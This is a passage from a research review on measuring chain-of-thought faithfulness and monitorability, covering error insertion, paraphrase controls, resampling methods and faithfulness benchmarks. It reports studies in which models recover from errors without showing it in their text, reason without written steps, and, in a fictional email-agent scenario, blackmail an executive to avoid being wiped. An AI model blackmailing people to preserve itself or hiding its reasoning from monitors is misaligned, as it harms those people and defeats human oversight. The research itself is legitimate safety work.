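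When the false statement inserted into a GSM8K solution gave a wrong answer, Llama usually treated it as the end of the solution, and 97.7% of the continuations were empty. Jia and Mu excluded these from their main results because Llama was deferring to a stated answer rather than reasoning from a wrong step.

DeepSeek only partly fits the pattern. It followed the most errors on BBH, where it was least accurate. But although it was much less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, it followed only slightly more errors on GSM8K and far fewer on MMLU and BBH. Jia and Mu attribute its low rates to self-checking learned in training. They also excluded DeepSeek solutions with fewer than four steps, which changed the mix of questions.

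Where Jia and Mu placed the errors may matter more. DeepSeek first reasons at length and then writes a shorter numbered solution, and they altered only the solution. The model may already have chosen its answer before writing the solution, so a wrong step there would have little effect even if the answer depended entirely on the longer reasoning. DeepSeek's low rates are therefore weak evidence of how much it depends on that reasoning.

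### What current models can do without writing

The three models Jia and Mu tested all have fewer than 10 billion parameters. If the hypothesis holds for larger models, the effect of an inserted error should depend on how much each model can do without written reasoning, and that amount is increasing.

One reason is ordinary progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers often measure that progress by perplexity:

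$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps, and that some changes in architecture help too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without written steps. Pretraining directly reduces perplexity, so developers will tend to improve this ability even if they aren't trying to.

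The UK AI Security Institute tracks related properties of new models before their release, and published its findings in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026). According to a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

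The earlier models therefore could not solve a 20-minute problem without written reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra may be able to. An inserted error that changed an earlier model's answer to such a problem might not change GPT-6 Astra's. A test result applies to one model on one class of task, so a developer who relies on it needs to repeat the test for each new model. Reporting the model's accuracy without written reasoning alongside each result would help readers see when a task had become easy enough for the model to do unaided.

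A model that can answer without its reasoning may still follow it. When Wang and colleagues cut short Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning on ARC Easy, its answers hardly changed. But when they replaced the reasoning with a complete argument for a different answer, the model usually gave that answer, even though the hypothesis predicts that it could have ignored the replacement. Accuracy without reasoning is a reason to expect a single wrong step to have a small effect, but the effect still has to be measured by inserting the error.

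### Needing the text does not make it faithful

On a hard enough task, a model may be able to reach the answer only through its written steps. Even then, the steps can leave out something that decided the answer, as in the triangle example. Jia and Mu say their test measures only whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the computation behind it.

Suppose a user who hopes to sell a company worth £1 million asks a model what it will be worth in ten years. The model assumes growth of 8% a year, writes out the value for each year, and arrives at £2.16 million. It can't do the whole calculation without writing it down, so if an experimenter raises the third year's figure from £1.26 million to £1.36 million, the final value rises to about £2.33 million and the reasoning passes the test. But the model might have assumed 5% if the user hadn't mentioned wanting to sell. The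 model writes only "assume growth of 8%", and editing the yearly figures can't show whether the user's remark affected that choice. The experimenter would have to remove the remark from the prompt and see whether the assumed growth rate changed.

The more a model can do without writing, the less of a longer task its text has to show. A model that needs written steps for a problem lasting several hours may still be able to do parts of it without them. If it can do work that would take a student 40 minutes without writing anything down, it might leave out a comparable amount between one step and the next. Even if every written step is necessary to the answer, the choice that decided the result could be missing from the text.

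## Error recovery and edits the model would not have written

If a model's answer stays the same after an error is inserted into its reasoning, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have read the text closely enough to correct the error. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of continuations by hand to separate recoveries that are visible in the text from those that aren't.

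### Visible and hidden recovery

Researchers inserted wrong numbers into correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for arithmetic word problems, then had each model continue from its own altered solution. They kept only errors that would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed them, so a correct answer meant that the model had recovered from the error.

In one problem, a farm has 10 acres and each acre produces 5 tons of grapes. The altered reasoning had 7 tons instead, but the model then multiplied 10 by 5. This recovery is visible, because a reader can see where the correct total came from. If the model had written that 10 times 7 is 70 and still given the right answer, the recovery would have been hidden. Yee and colleagues call the two kinds "faithful" and "unfaithful", but these labels refer only to whether the text supports the answer. They also count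 a correct recalculation as faithful when the model doesn't comment on the error. Jia and Mu's annotators would probably have called that a silent bypass.

The table shows how often each model recovered on GSM8K when the researchers added 1 or 101 to a calculated number:

| Model | Error | Recovered | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
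| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, which is easier to notice. GPT-4 usually wrote out the correction, while Claude almost never did. A hidden recovery misleads anyone relying on the text, because the number shown there isn't the one that produced the answer.

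Yee and colleagues conclude that visible and hidden recoveries have distinct mechanisms, because changes to the test affected them differently. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two rates are shares of the same total. Once GPT-4 recovers from nearly every error, visible recoveries can rise only if hidden ones fall. Whether a model reports a repair may also depend partly on habit. When the prompt asked Claude to notice and fix mistakes, its visible recoveries on GSM8K rose from 3% to 16%, but its total recoveries only from 70% to 77%.

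GPT-4's recovery rate also depended on where the error was. It recovered from 95% of errors in numbers it could look up earlier in the text, 79% of errors in newly calculated numbers, and 26% of errors when the wrong result already appeared twice. This supports the idea that inserted errors spread further in multistep arithmetic than on GSM8K partly because the correct number is harder to find.

A model can also recover only partly from an error. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. After the researchers changed Samantha's amount to $123, the model calculated $173 for Daisy but then used $125 for Samantha when adding the amounts, so its total was $398 instead of $400. A test that records only final answers would classify this as ordinary error propagation.

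Some newer models also leave most of their recoveries out of their written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek-R1 models answered 55% to 78% of altered GSM8K problems correctly while leaving the error in their reasoning, and corrected it openly in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43% and silently in 20%. The paper argues that in the silent cases the models repaired the error internally rather than bypassing their reasoning, though the text alone can't confirm this.

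### Seven kinds of edit

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested seven edits to the reasoning of nine open models trained to reason at length. They used 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They made each edit 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the model's own reasoning and sampled eight continuations.

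The table gives results for two of the models on maths after an edit 10% of the way through. The changes in length are averages over all five positions and leave out the inserted text:

| Edit | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B correct | Change in length | QwQ-32B correct | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 99.0% | +1% | 99.4% | +8% |
| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | 81.3% | −62% | 99.1% | −44% |
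| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | 98.0% | +54% | 84.7% | +167% |
| Random characters | 98.8% | +6% | 98.5% | +6% |
| Wrong step | 98.8% | +10% | 99.4% | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | 99.0% | +15% | 99.6% | +18% |
| Opening of reasoning on another topic | 91.8% | +22% | 96.6% | +35% |

Most models recovered from most edits. QwQ-32B still answered 99% of the logic problems correctly after five wrong steps, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between one wrong step and the next. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five. Irrelevant text sometimes lowered accuracy more than a wrong step did. The opening of a text on another topic, inserted early in the reasoning, cut EXAONE-Deep-32B's maths score to 49%, while a wrong step at the same point left it at 99%.

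Since every model had already solved these problems, a single wrong step was unlikely to have much effect. Some of the "wrong" steps may have been right. One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front of it. The researchers' printed example of a wrong step gives the new number as 500 plus the original and as 12 less than nine times the original, both of which are true.

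Even so, the continuations show that the models often responded to the inserted text. After an inserted Wikipedia paragraph about slavery, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and noted that its problem was about a two-digit number. Sentences expressing doubt normally make up about 15% of these models' reasoning. That share rose right after most kinds of edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

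A change in the length of the reasoning is also a sign that an edit had an effect, even when the answer stays the same. QwQ-32B's reasoning grew by 16% after a wrong step and 8% after a correct one, so about half of the 16% increase seems to come from the error itself. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote at least four times as much as usual after each of the seven edits, including the correct step.

von Recum and colleagues consider doubt a central mechanism of recovery. To test this, they added the word "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of problems that a model answered correctly in most of its continuations by 21 percentage points after an early opening on another topic, but by less than 1 point after a wrong step. Most models already recovered from nearly all the wrong steps, which left little room for improvement. *Language Models Steer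 on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) also found that inserted expressions of uncertainty steered four open models away from wrong paths. But the models were poor at monitoring their own reasoning, and they corrected fewer than 40% of errors even when told where to look. Doubt can evidently start a recovery, but the model still has to find the right answer.

### When paraphrasing does more harm than an error

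Paraphrasing is a common control edit, but in this experiment it was often the most harmful of the seven edits. After a paraphrase 10% of the way through the reasoning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 78% of the maths problems correctly, compared with 92% after a wrong step. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the figures were 83% and 98%. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B stayed at 99% or above after either edit.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B failed about 1% of the time after a wrong step was inserted and 19% of the time after a paraphrase. Subtracting the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the wrong step would therefore give the absurd result that inserting an error prevents failures.

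Lost information doesn't seem to explain much of this, because GPT-5.1 judged 92% to 98% of sampled paraphrases equivalent to the originals. But the paraphrases also removed expressions of doubt. The original reasoning about the two-digit number began with "Okay" and went on to "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", while the paraphrase opened with a plain statement of the task. Only about 7% of the sentences in the paraphrased reasoning expressed doubt, half the usual share. The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of their sentences, and several wrote much less. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations could distinguish paraphrased reasoning from the original with up to 99.6% accuracy.

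The wording of a reasoning model's text can affect how the model continues, even when the information stays the same. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, but they tested a model from before models were trained to reason at length. For newer models, a paraphrase used as a control should at least keep the hedges and self-checks. A correct step written by another model seems to be a safer control, since R1-Distill-Qwen-14B still scored 99% after one.

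### Sampling the model's own alternatives

Most of the paraphrases and handwritten errors above are off-policy edits, which insert text the model probably would not have written at that point. An on-policy edit uses text the model could plausibly have written. The easiest way to get such text is to go back to an earlier point and have the model write the next sentence again.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this to measure how much each sentence matters. For a sentence $S_i$, they compare 100 continuations that keep it with 100 that start just before it, where the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They discard the runs in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, and then compare the distributions of final answers:

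$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\big]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the answer with the sentence kept, $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer after resampling, and $\not\approx$ means an automatic similarity measure falls below a threshold. If the model answers correctly in 80% of runs with the sentence and 50% without it, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

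In one example, a model must work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, so the model's initial reasoning leads toward 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero, so the answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply. A truncation test at that point would miss the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

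Across 20 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty had more effect than calculations did. It is hard to tell from the text alone which sentences have more effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar steps in the same geometry solution. One raises the possibility that the model made an error in the problem setup, and the other that it misplaced point A. The step about point A raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%, while the step about the setup had no effect on it.

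Du and colleagues score a step by how much writing it changes the probability of the final answer. A step that the model was certain to write therefore scores zero, even if the answer depends on it entirely, because the probability before the step already reflects that the model will write it. Discarding alternatives similar to the step is meant to avoid this problem, but Du and colleagues do not discard them.

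### Resilience

Removing a sentence may achieve little if the model expresses the same idea three sentences later. *Thought Branches* measures this with resilience, the number of resamplings needed to keep an idea from returning:

1. Resample the reasoning from the target sentence onwards.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the count and resample from that sentence.
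4. Stop when no new sentence is close enough, or after a set number of rounds.

A stricter version of importance then uses only the runs in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\big]$$

The researchers applied these measures to a fictional scenario in which an AI system called Alex manages a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, an executive, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival". The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and resampled every sentence 100 times.

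Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points if there were only two outcomes, each near 50%. Plans to use the affair as leverage mattered more. The researchers suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations.

The self-preservation result is a reason not to take a stated motive at face value, but it doesn't show that the models lacked the motive. The emails still announce the wipe after the sentence is removed, and a model can act on that information without restating it. The researchers acknowledge that their null result isn't definitive. Plans also score high partly because of how the measure works. If the model never writes a plan to threaten Kyle during a run, it usually won't threaten him, whatever led to that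 decision.

### Handwritten and resampled insertions

*Thought Branches* also compares ways of inserting an idea that might discourage blackmail, such as doubt, an ethical concern or a suggestion to pause. The off-policy insertions were handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written elsewhere. To make the on-policy insertions, the researchers sampled many candidates for the next sentence and kept those close to the intended meaning. The off-policy insertions had an average effect on the blackmail rate of close to zero. The on-policy insertions had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

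Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that reasoning models detect edits to their reasoning with only very modest accuracy, and are about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. This makes it less likely that the models in the blackmail scenario recognised the handwritten sentences as foreign and dismissed them. The models didn't usually ignore these sentences, since their plans changed right after 65% of them, compared with 67% of the resampled ones. In one case, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led a model to stop thinking about Kyle's passcode and consider exploiting his affair. Edits like this could change many plans without reducing blackmail overall.

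A model's continuation depends only on the text before it, so the same sentence has the same effect whether the model sampled it or an experimenter typed it. The larger effect of resampled sentences must therefore come from which sentences each method supplies. In the "pause" category, one handwritten sentence was "Wait, let me think about this more carefully", while one resampled sentence was "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess", which also gives the model something else to do. The similarity measure put both in the same category, so some of the larger effect may come from the extra suggestion. A fairer comparison would have people check that both sets of sentences contain the same amount of information.

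The contrast was also specific to decisions like this one. On maths problems, 32% of the resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones. The researchers suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. Off-policy edits can therefore work well for testing calculations, although the errors may not be typical. Yee and colleagues examined 74 solutions that GPT-4 had got wrong without interference, and only 7 contained the kind of calculation error they had been inserting. The mismatch also matters in training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that practice on inserted errors did not teach models to correct their own.

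### Continuing hinted reasoning without the hint

Resampling can also show where in the reasoning a hint has its effect. In the transplant experiment from *Thought Branches*, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. The researchers found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

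The more of the reasoning the researchers transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many choices along the way instead of causing one obvious falsehood. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

The rise itself is weak evidence about hints, because the researchers selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and any reasoning that leads to an answer will tend to make it more likely as the model reads more of it. Du and colleagues also found gradual rises without hints. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning at length, approached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. A better control would be to transplant reasoning that reached the same wrong answers without a hint. The experiment does show that most of the hinted reasoning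 contained no single step that an unhinted model would immediately reject.

A second study in *Thought Branches* found a similar pattern in hiring. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in the name, which suggested a Black woman or a White man. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning, but the names affected which considerations came up. On average, the presence or absence of certain kinds of sentence accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, although this estimate comes from a regression, not resampling.

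### The price of resampling

These measurements need a lot of computing. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of one such solution takes 14,400 runs and roughly 30 million tokens. *Thought Branches* describes the method as better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also criticizes the amount of computing required, and instead fits a causal model of how each part of the reasoning affects later parts.

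Using fewer samples makes the results noisier. Du and colleagues used 50 continuations per step, so the standard error of a difference between two steps can reach 10 percentage points. With hundreds of steps, many would appear to matter by chance. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts across the whole sequence instead of testing each step separately, and they still had to leave out reasoning longer than 600 steps.

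The similarity threshold also affects the results. *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* set it at the median similarity in their data. A lower threshold would count more sentences as repeats and make ideas look more resilient. An automatic measure may also treat "the answer is 19 bits" and "the answer is 20 bits" as the same idea. And if the model repeats a sentence in 95 of 100 resamples, only five runs are left for measuring what happens without it.

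On-policy sampling also can't supply a sentence the model never writes. To test how a model responds to a mistake it almost never makes, a researcher still has to write the mistake by hand.

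## Checking the tests against cases with known answers

Different tests often give the same model very different scores, as truncation and replaced reasoning did for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Easy. To find out which scores measure faithfulness, researchers need explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Nobody can look up a model's real reasons, so they use substitutes:

| Source of the label | How researchers get it | Main weakness |
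|---|---|---|
| Edited model | Give a model a false fact that makes one explanation true and another false | The edit may fail, and the explanations are artificial |
| Human annotation | Have people read the reasoning and judge it | People see only the text |
| Planted cause | Add a hint, or train a model to justify given answers | The planted cause may not be the real one, or may not resemble ordinary cases |

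### Editing a model so that one explanation is false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, start with a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" They give one copy of a model the false fact that she is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A faithfulness metric applied to the first copy should score this explanation above one that says she is a lawyer.

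The share of pairs that a metric ranks correctly is its causal diagnosticity:

$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} d(u,v)$$

Here $Z$ is the set of pairs, and in each pair $u$ is the faithful explanation and $v$ is the unfaithful one. The value of $d$ is 1 if the metric scores $u$ higher, 0.5 if the scores tie and 0 if it scores $v$ higher, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

In the main experiments, the researchers edited the model simply by stating the false fact in the prompt. They also wrote the explanations themselves, because the models' own explanations often didn't mention the edited fact. There were four tasks:

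| Task | Example | Reason in one copy | Reason in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | Paris is the capital of France | Paris is a city in France (the capital is now Lyon) |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apple and grape | Dog and grape |
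| Multi-step reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has 4, Eastwood 7 | Baldwin has 3, Eastwood 7 |

The next table gives the diagnosticity of each metric for Qwen2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP compares how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation:

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
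|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler text | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Truncation | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Error insertion | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning first | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
| CC-SHAP, answer first | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
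| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Filler text did best overall and was the only metric to beat chance significantly on every task with both models. Zaman and Srivastava write that none of the other metrics beat chance significantly on multi-step reasoning. CC-SHAP's 0.66 for Gemma looks like an exception, since with 200 questions it is more than four standard errors above 0.5.

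The researchers acknowledge that the analogy results are unreliable. If an edit works, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This happened for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the models had learned the real capitals too thoroughly.

### What the winning metric detects

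The filler metric takes the score a model gives its answer after reading the explanation and subtracts the score it gives the same answer after reading filler. Zaman and Srivastava got better results on most tasks when they replaced every explanation with the same three filler tokens. But if both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer, this subtracts the same amount from each, so the comparison depends only on which explanation makes the model more confident.

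If the prompt says that Rihanna is a researcher, a model could easily become less confident after reading that she is a lawyer. The metric's success may therefore show only that it can detect explanations that contradict the prompt. Many unfaithful explanations contradict nothing. The benchmark doesn't test, for example, whether the metric can detect a sound derivation that leaves out the hint that decided the answer.

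Simulatability scored about 0.5 largely because of how it was set up here. The observer had to predict the model's answer to the original question, and both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so most comparisons were bound to be ties. The result doesn't apply to Mayne and colleagues' version, in which observers predict answers to other prompts. The benchmark also can't assess tests that insert words into the prompt, because the model has to write a new explanation for those.

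The results depend heavily on how the tests are scored. Zaman and Srivastava's preprint counted ties as failures, and under that rule a filler test that recorded only whether the answer changed ranked 0.8% of Qwen's fact-checking pairs correctly. The published version gives the same test 0.5, so nearly every pair must have been a tie. Measuring the change in the answer's score instead raised the result to 0.83. The preprint also named paraphrase as the most reliable metric. It gave the score-change version of the filler test 0.28 for Gemma on fact-checking, while the published paper gives 0.89.

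### Labels from human readers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, relied on human judgement instead. They collected over 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful.

Annotators were told not to confuse faithfulness with correctness, since an explanation can accurately report a model's mistaken argument. They were to mark reasoning as unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, or if it had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. The most common sign was a skipped step (24% of unfaithful cases), followed by arguing mainly for the chosen option (20%).

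Agreement between the annotators' final labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the annotators had already discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so we can infer little from these figures about how often two people would agree independently.

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors using these labels. Language models prompted to judge the reasoning generally did best. Error insertion did well on algebra, with an F1 score of 67 for Llama-3.1-8B, but scored only 15 for GPT-4o-mini on biology. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because each step in algebra depends closely on the one before, while an edit to a looser argument often changes a step that didn't matter.

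### Wrong answers predict the unfaithful label

In July 2026, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, re-analysed the benchmark's released data. They were particularly interested in its step-removal score, which deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \setminus c_i)\big|$$

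Here $C$ is the reasoning, $c_i$ is one of its $T$ steps and $a$ is the answer. A higher score should mean more faithful reasoning, but the score had an AUROC of 0.349 against the human labels, and reversing it would have raised the AUROC to 0.651.

Predicting unfaithful reasoning whenever the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696. No automatic metric did better, although this method isn't a usable detector because it requires the correct answer. It works because wrong answers were more common among the cases labelled unfaithful (233 of 340, or 69%) than among those labelled faithful (281 of 963, or 29%). For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUROC is (1 + the difference between these shares) / 2, or about 0.70 here.

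A prompted judge did better still. GPT-4o-mini read each question and the reasoning, without the correct answer, and reached 0.782 on the full set of 1,303 cases. Wrong answers alone scored 0.703 on the same cases. The other rows in the table use the 633 cases that had all the necessary measurements, on which the judge scored 0.771:

| Signal | All answers | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
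|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Total number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.696 | | |
| Prompted judge (all 1,303 cases) | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

Testing right and wrong answers separately removes any advantage from guessing based on correctness. Among wrong answers, none of the automatic metrics was detectably better than chance. Among right answers, counting unsupported steps worked about as well as counting all the steps, so that metric may have been measuring little more than length. The judge's score also fell on wrong answers but stayed above chance, so it was doing more than spotting mistakes.

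### Why step removal may rank explanations backwards

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that truly solved a problem can rebuild a missing step. Suppose four tickets cost £12 each, plus a £3 fee per ticket. A model writes that each ticket costs £15 with the fee, and then that four cost £60. If an experimenter deletes the first step, the model can easily add 12 and 3 again. If the probability of £60 falls from 0.99 to 0.97 without the first step and to 0.95 without the second, the average change is 0.03.

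A second model can't do the calculation, so it guesses £60 and writes two steps that lead to that answer. With both steps, the probability of £60 is 0.95, but it falls to 0.65 without the first and 0.45 without the second. The average change is 0.40, so this model's reasoning scores as far more faithful than the first model's.

The benchmark's averages follow this pattern. Among correct answers, reasoning labelled faithful scored 0.230 on average, and reasoning labelled as a justification after the fact scored 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that step removal measures how closely the answer is tied to the text. If so, the score may show whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, but not whether that reasoning is faithful.

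Their explanation doesn't account for why deleting a step would matter if the second model had settled on £60 before writing anything. A simpler possibility is that uncertain answers change more after any edit, and that people more often label reasoning about hard questions as unfaithful. Shen and colleagues found more unfaithful labels on hard logic questions (38%) than on easy ones (18%). Deleting an irrelevant sentence as a control would help show how much of the score reflects uncertainty alone.

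### What annotators can't see

All these comparisons treat the human labels as correct, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies to these labels too. The annotators read only the text, so they may have labelled how plausible the reasoning was rather than whether it matched the model's computation.

Some of Shen and colleagues' published examples support this worry. One question asks what "coma" originally stood for. A model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and so didn't stand for any phrase, then chose the correct option. The annotators labelled this unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning", although the steps seem consistent. In another case, the stated reason for the label is that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". Neither judgement used evidence about the model's computation.

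The opposite mistake is probably harder to avoid. Angdembay and colleagues show an algebra problem that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong on its own. When a user suggested the correct option, the model wrote a clean derivation of it without mentioning the suggestion. A reader who saw only that derivation would have no reason to doubt it.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning cannot be observed. They argue that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible traces, but leave it to future work to check whether those traces match the model's actual decision process. Until someone does, the judge's lead is hard to interpret, because a language model that looks for gaps and contradictions will tend to agree with people who look for the same things, whether or not either is right about the model.

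The annotators also probably knew which answers were correct, which could have made them more suspicious of wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues raise this objection and reply that their results hold with a separate yes-or-no label in the data, but the two labels agree in 95.7% of cases, so this is a weak check. The size of the link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers also differs between versions of the data. In the figures Shen and colleagues published, 52% of unfaithful cases had wrong answers, compared with 69% in the later release. Unfaithful cases with right answers fell from 185 to 107, even though the total number of cases grew.

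### Scores that follow accuracy

Correctness can also distort scores that involve no annotators. To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, and they treated frequent agreement as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. But if a model is right 95% of the time both ways, its answers must agree on at least 90% of questions, so an accurate model will always get a bad score.

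Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a different problem with weak models. Some of these tend to choose the same letter whatever the question says, so their answers also agree with and without reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model still chose the same letter without reasoning. They then divided the original score $U$ by this rate $N$:

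$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

A model that always answers A and one that answers every question correctly without reasoning both have $U = 1$, but their normalised scores differ. The first model also has $N = 1$, so its normalised score is 1. For the second, with four options, shuffling leaves the right answer at the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so $N$ is about 0.25 and the normalised score is about 4.

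Across three families of open models, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original score but 74% of the variation in the normalised one. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score so closely tied to accuracy is a useful measure of faithfulness, and they caution against using it. Some of the 74% may come from the normalisation, since $N$ is low for models that still choose the right answer when its letter changes. But the problem with accurate models doesn't depend on the normalisation, and it affects any test that counts unchanged answers as unfaithful.

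Bentham and colleagues also suggest that a capable model may store in its weights the information its written steps would have supplied. If so, an unchanged answer would not show that the steps are unfaithful.

### Cases with a planted cause

Angdembay and colleagues also answered the objection about annotators by building cases that needed none. They took problems that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again, adding the remark "I think the answer is" followed by the correct option. If the model switched to that option without mentioning the remark, they kept its reasoning. They compared this with the model's reasoning on problems it had solved unaided. Step removal again ranked the two groups in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B.

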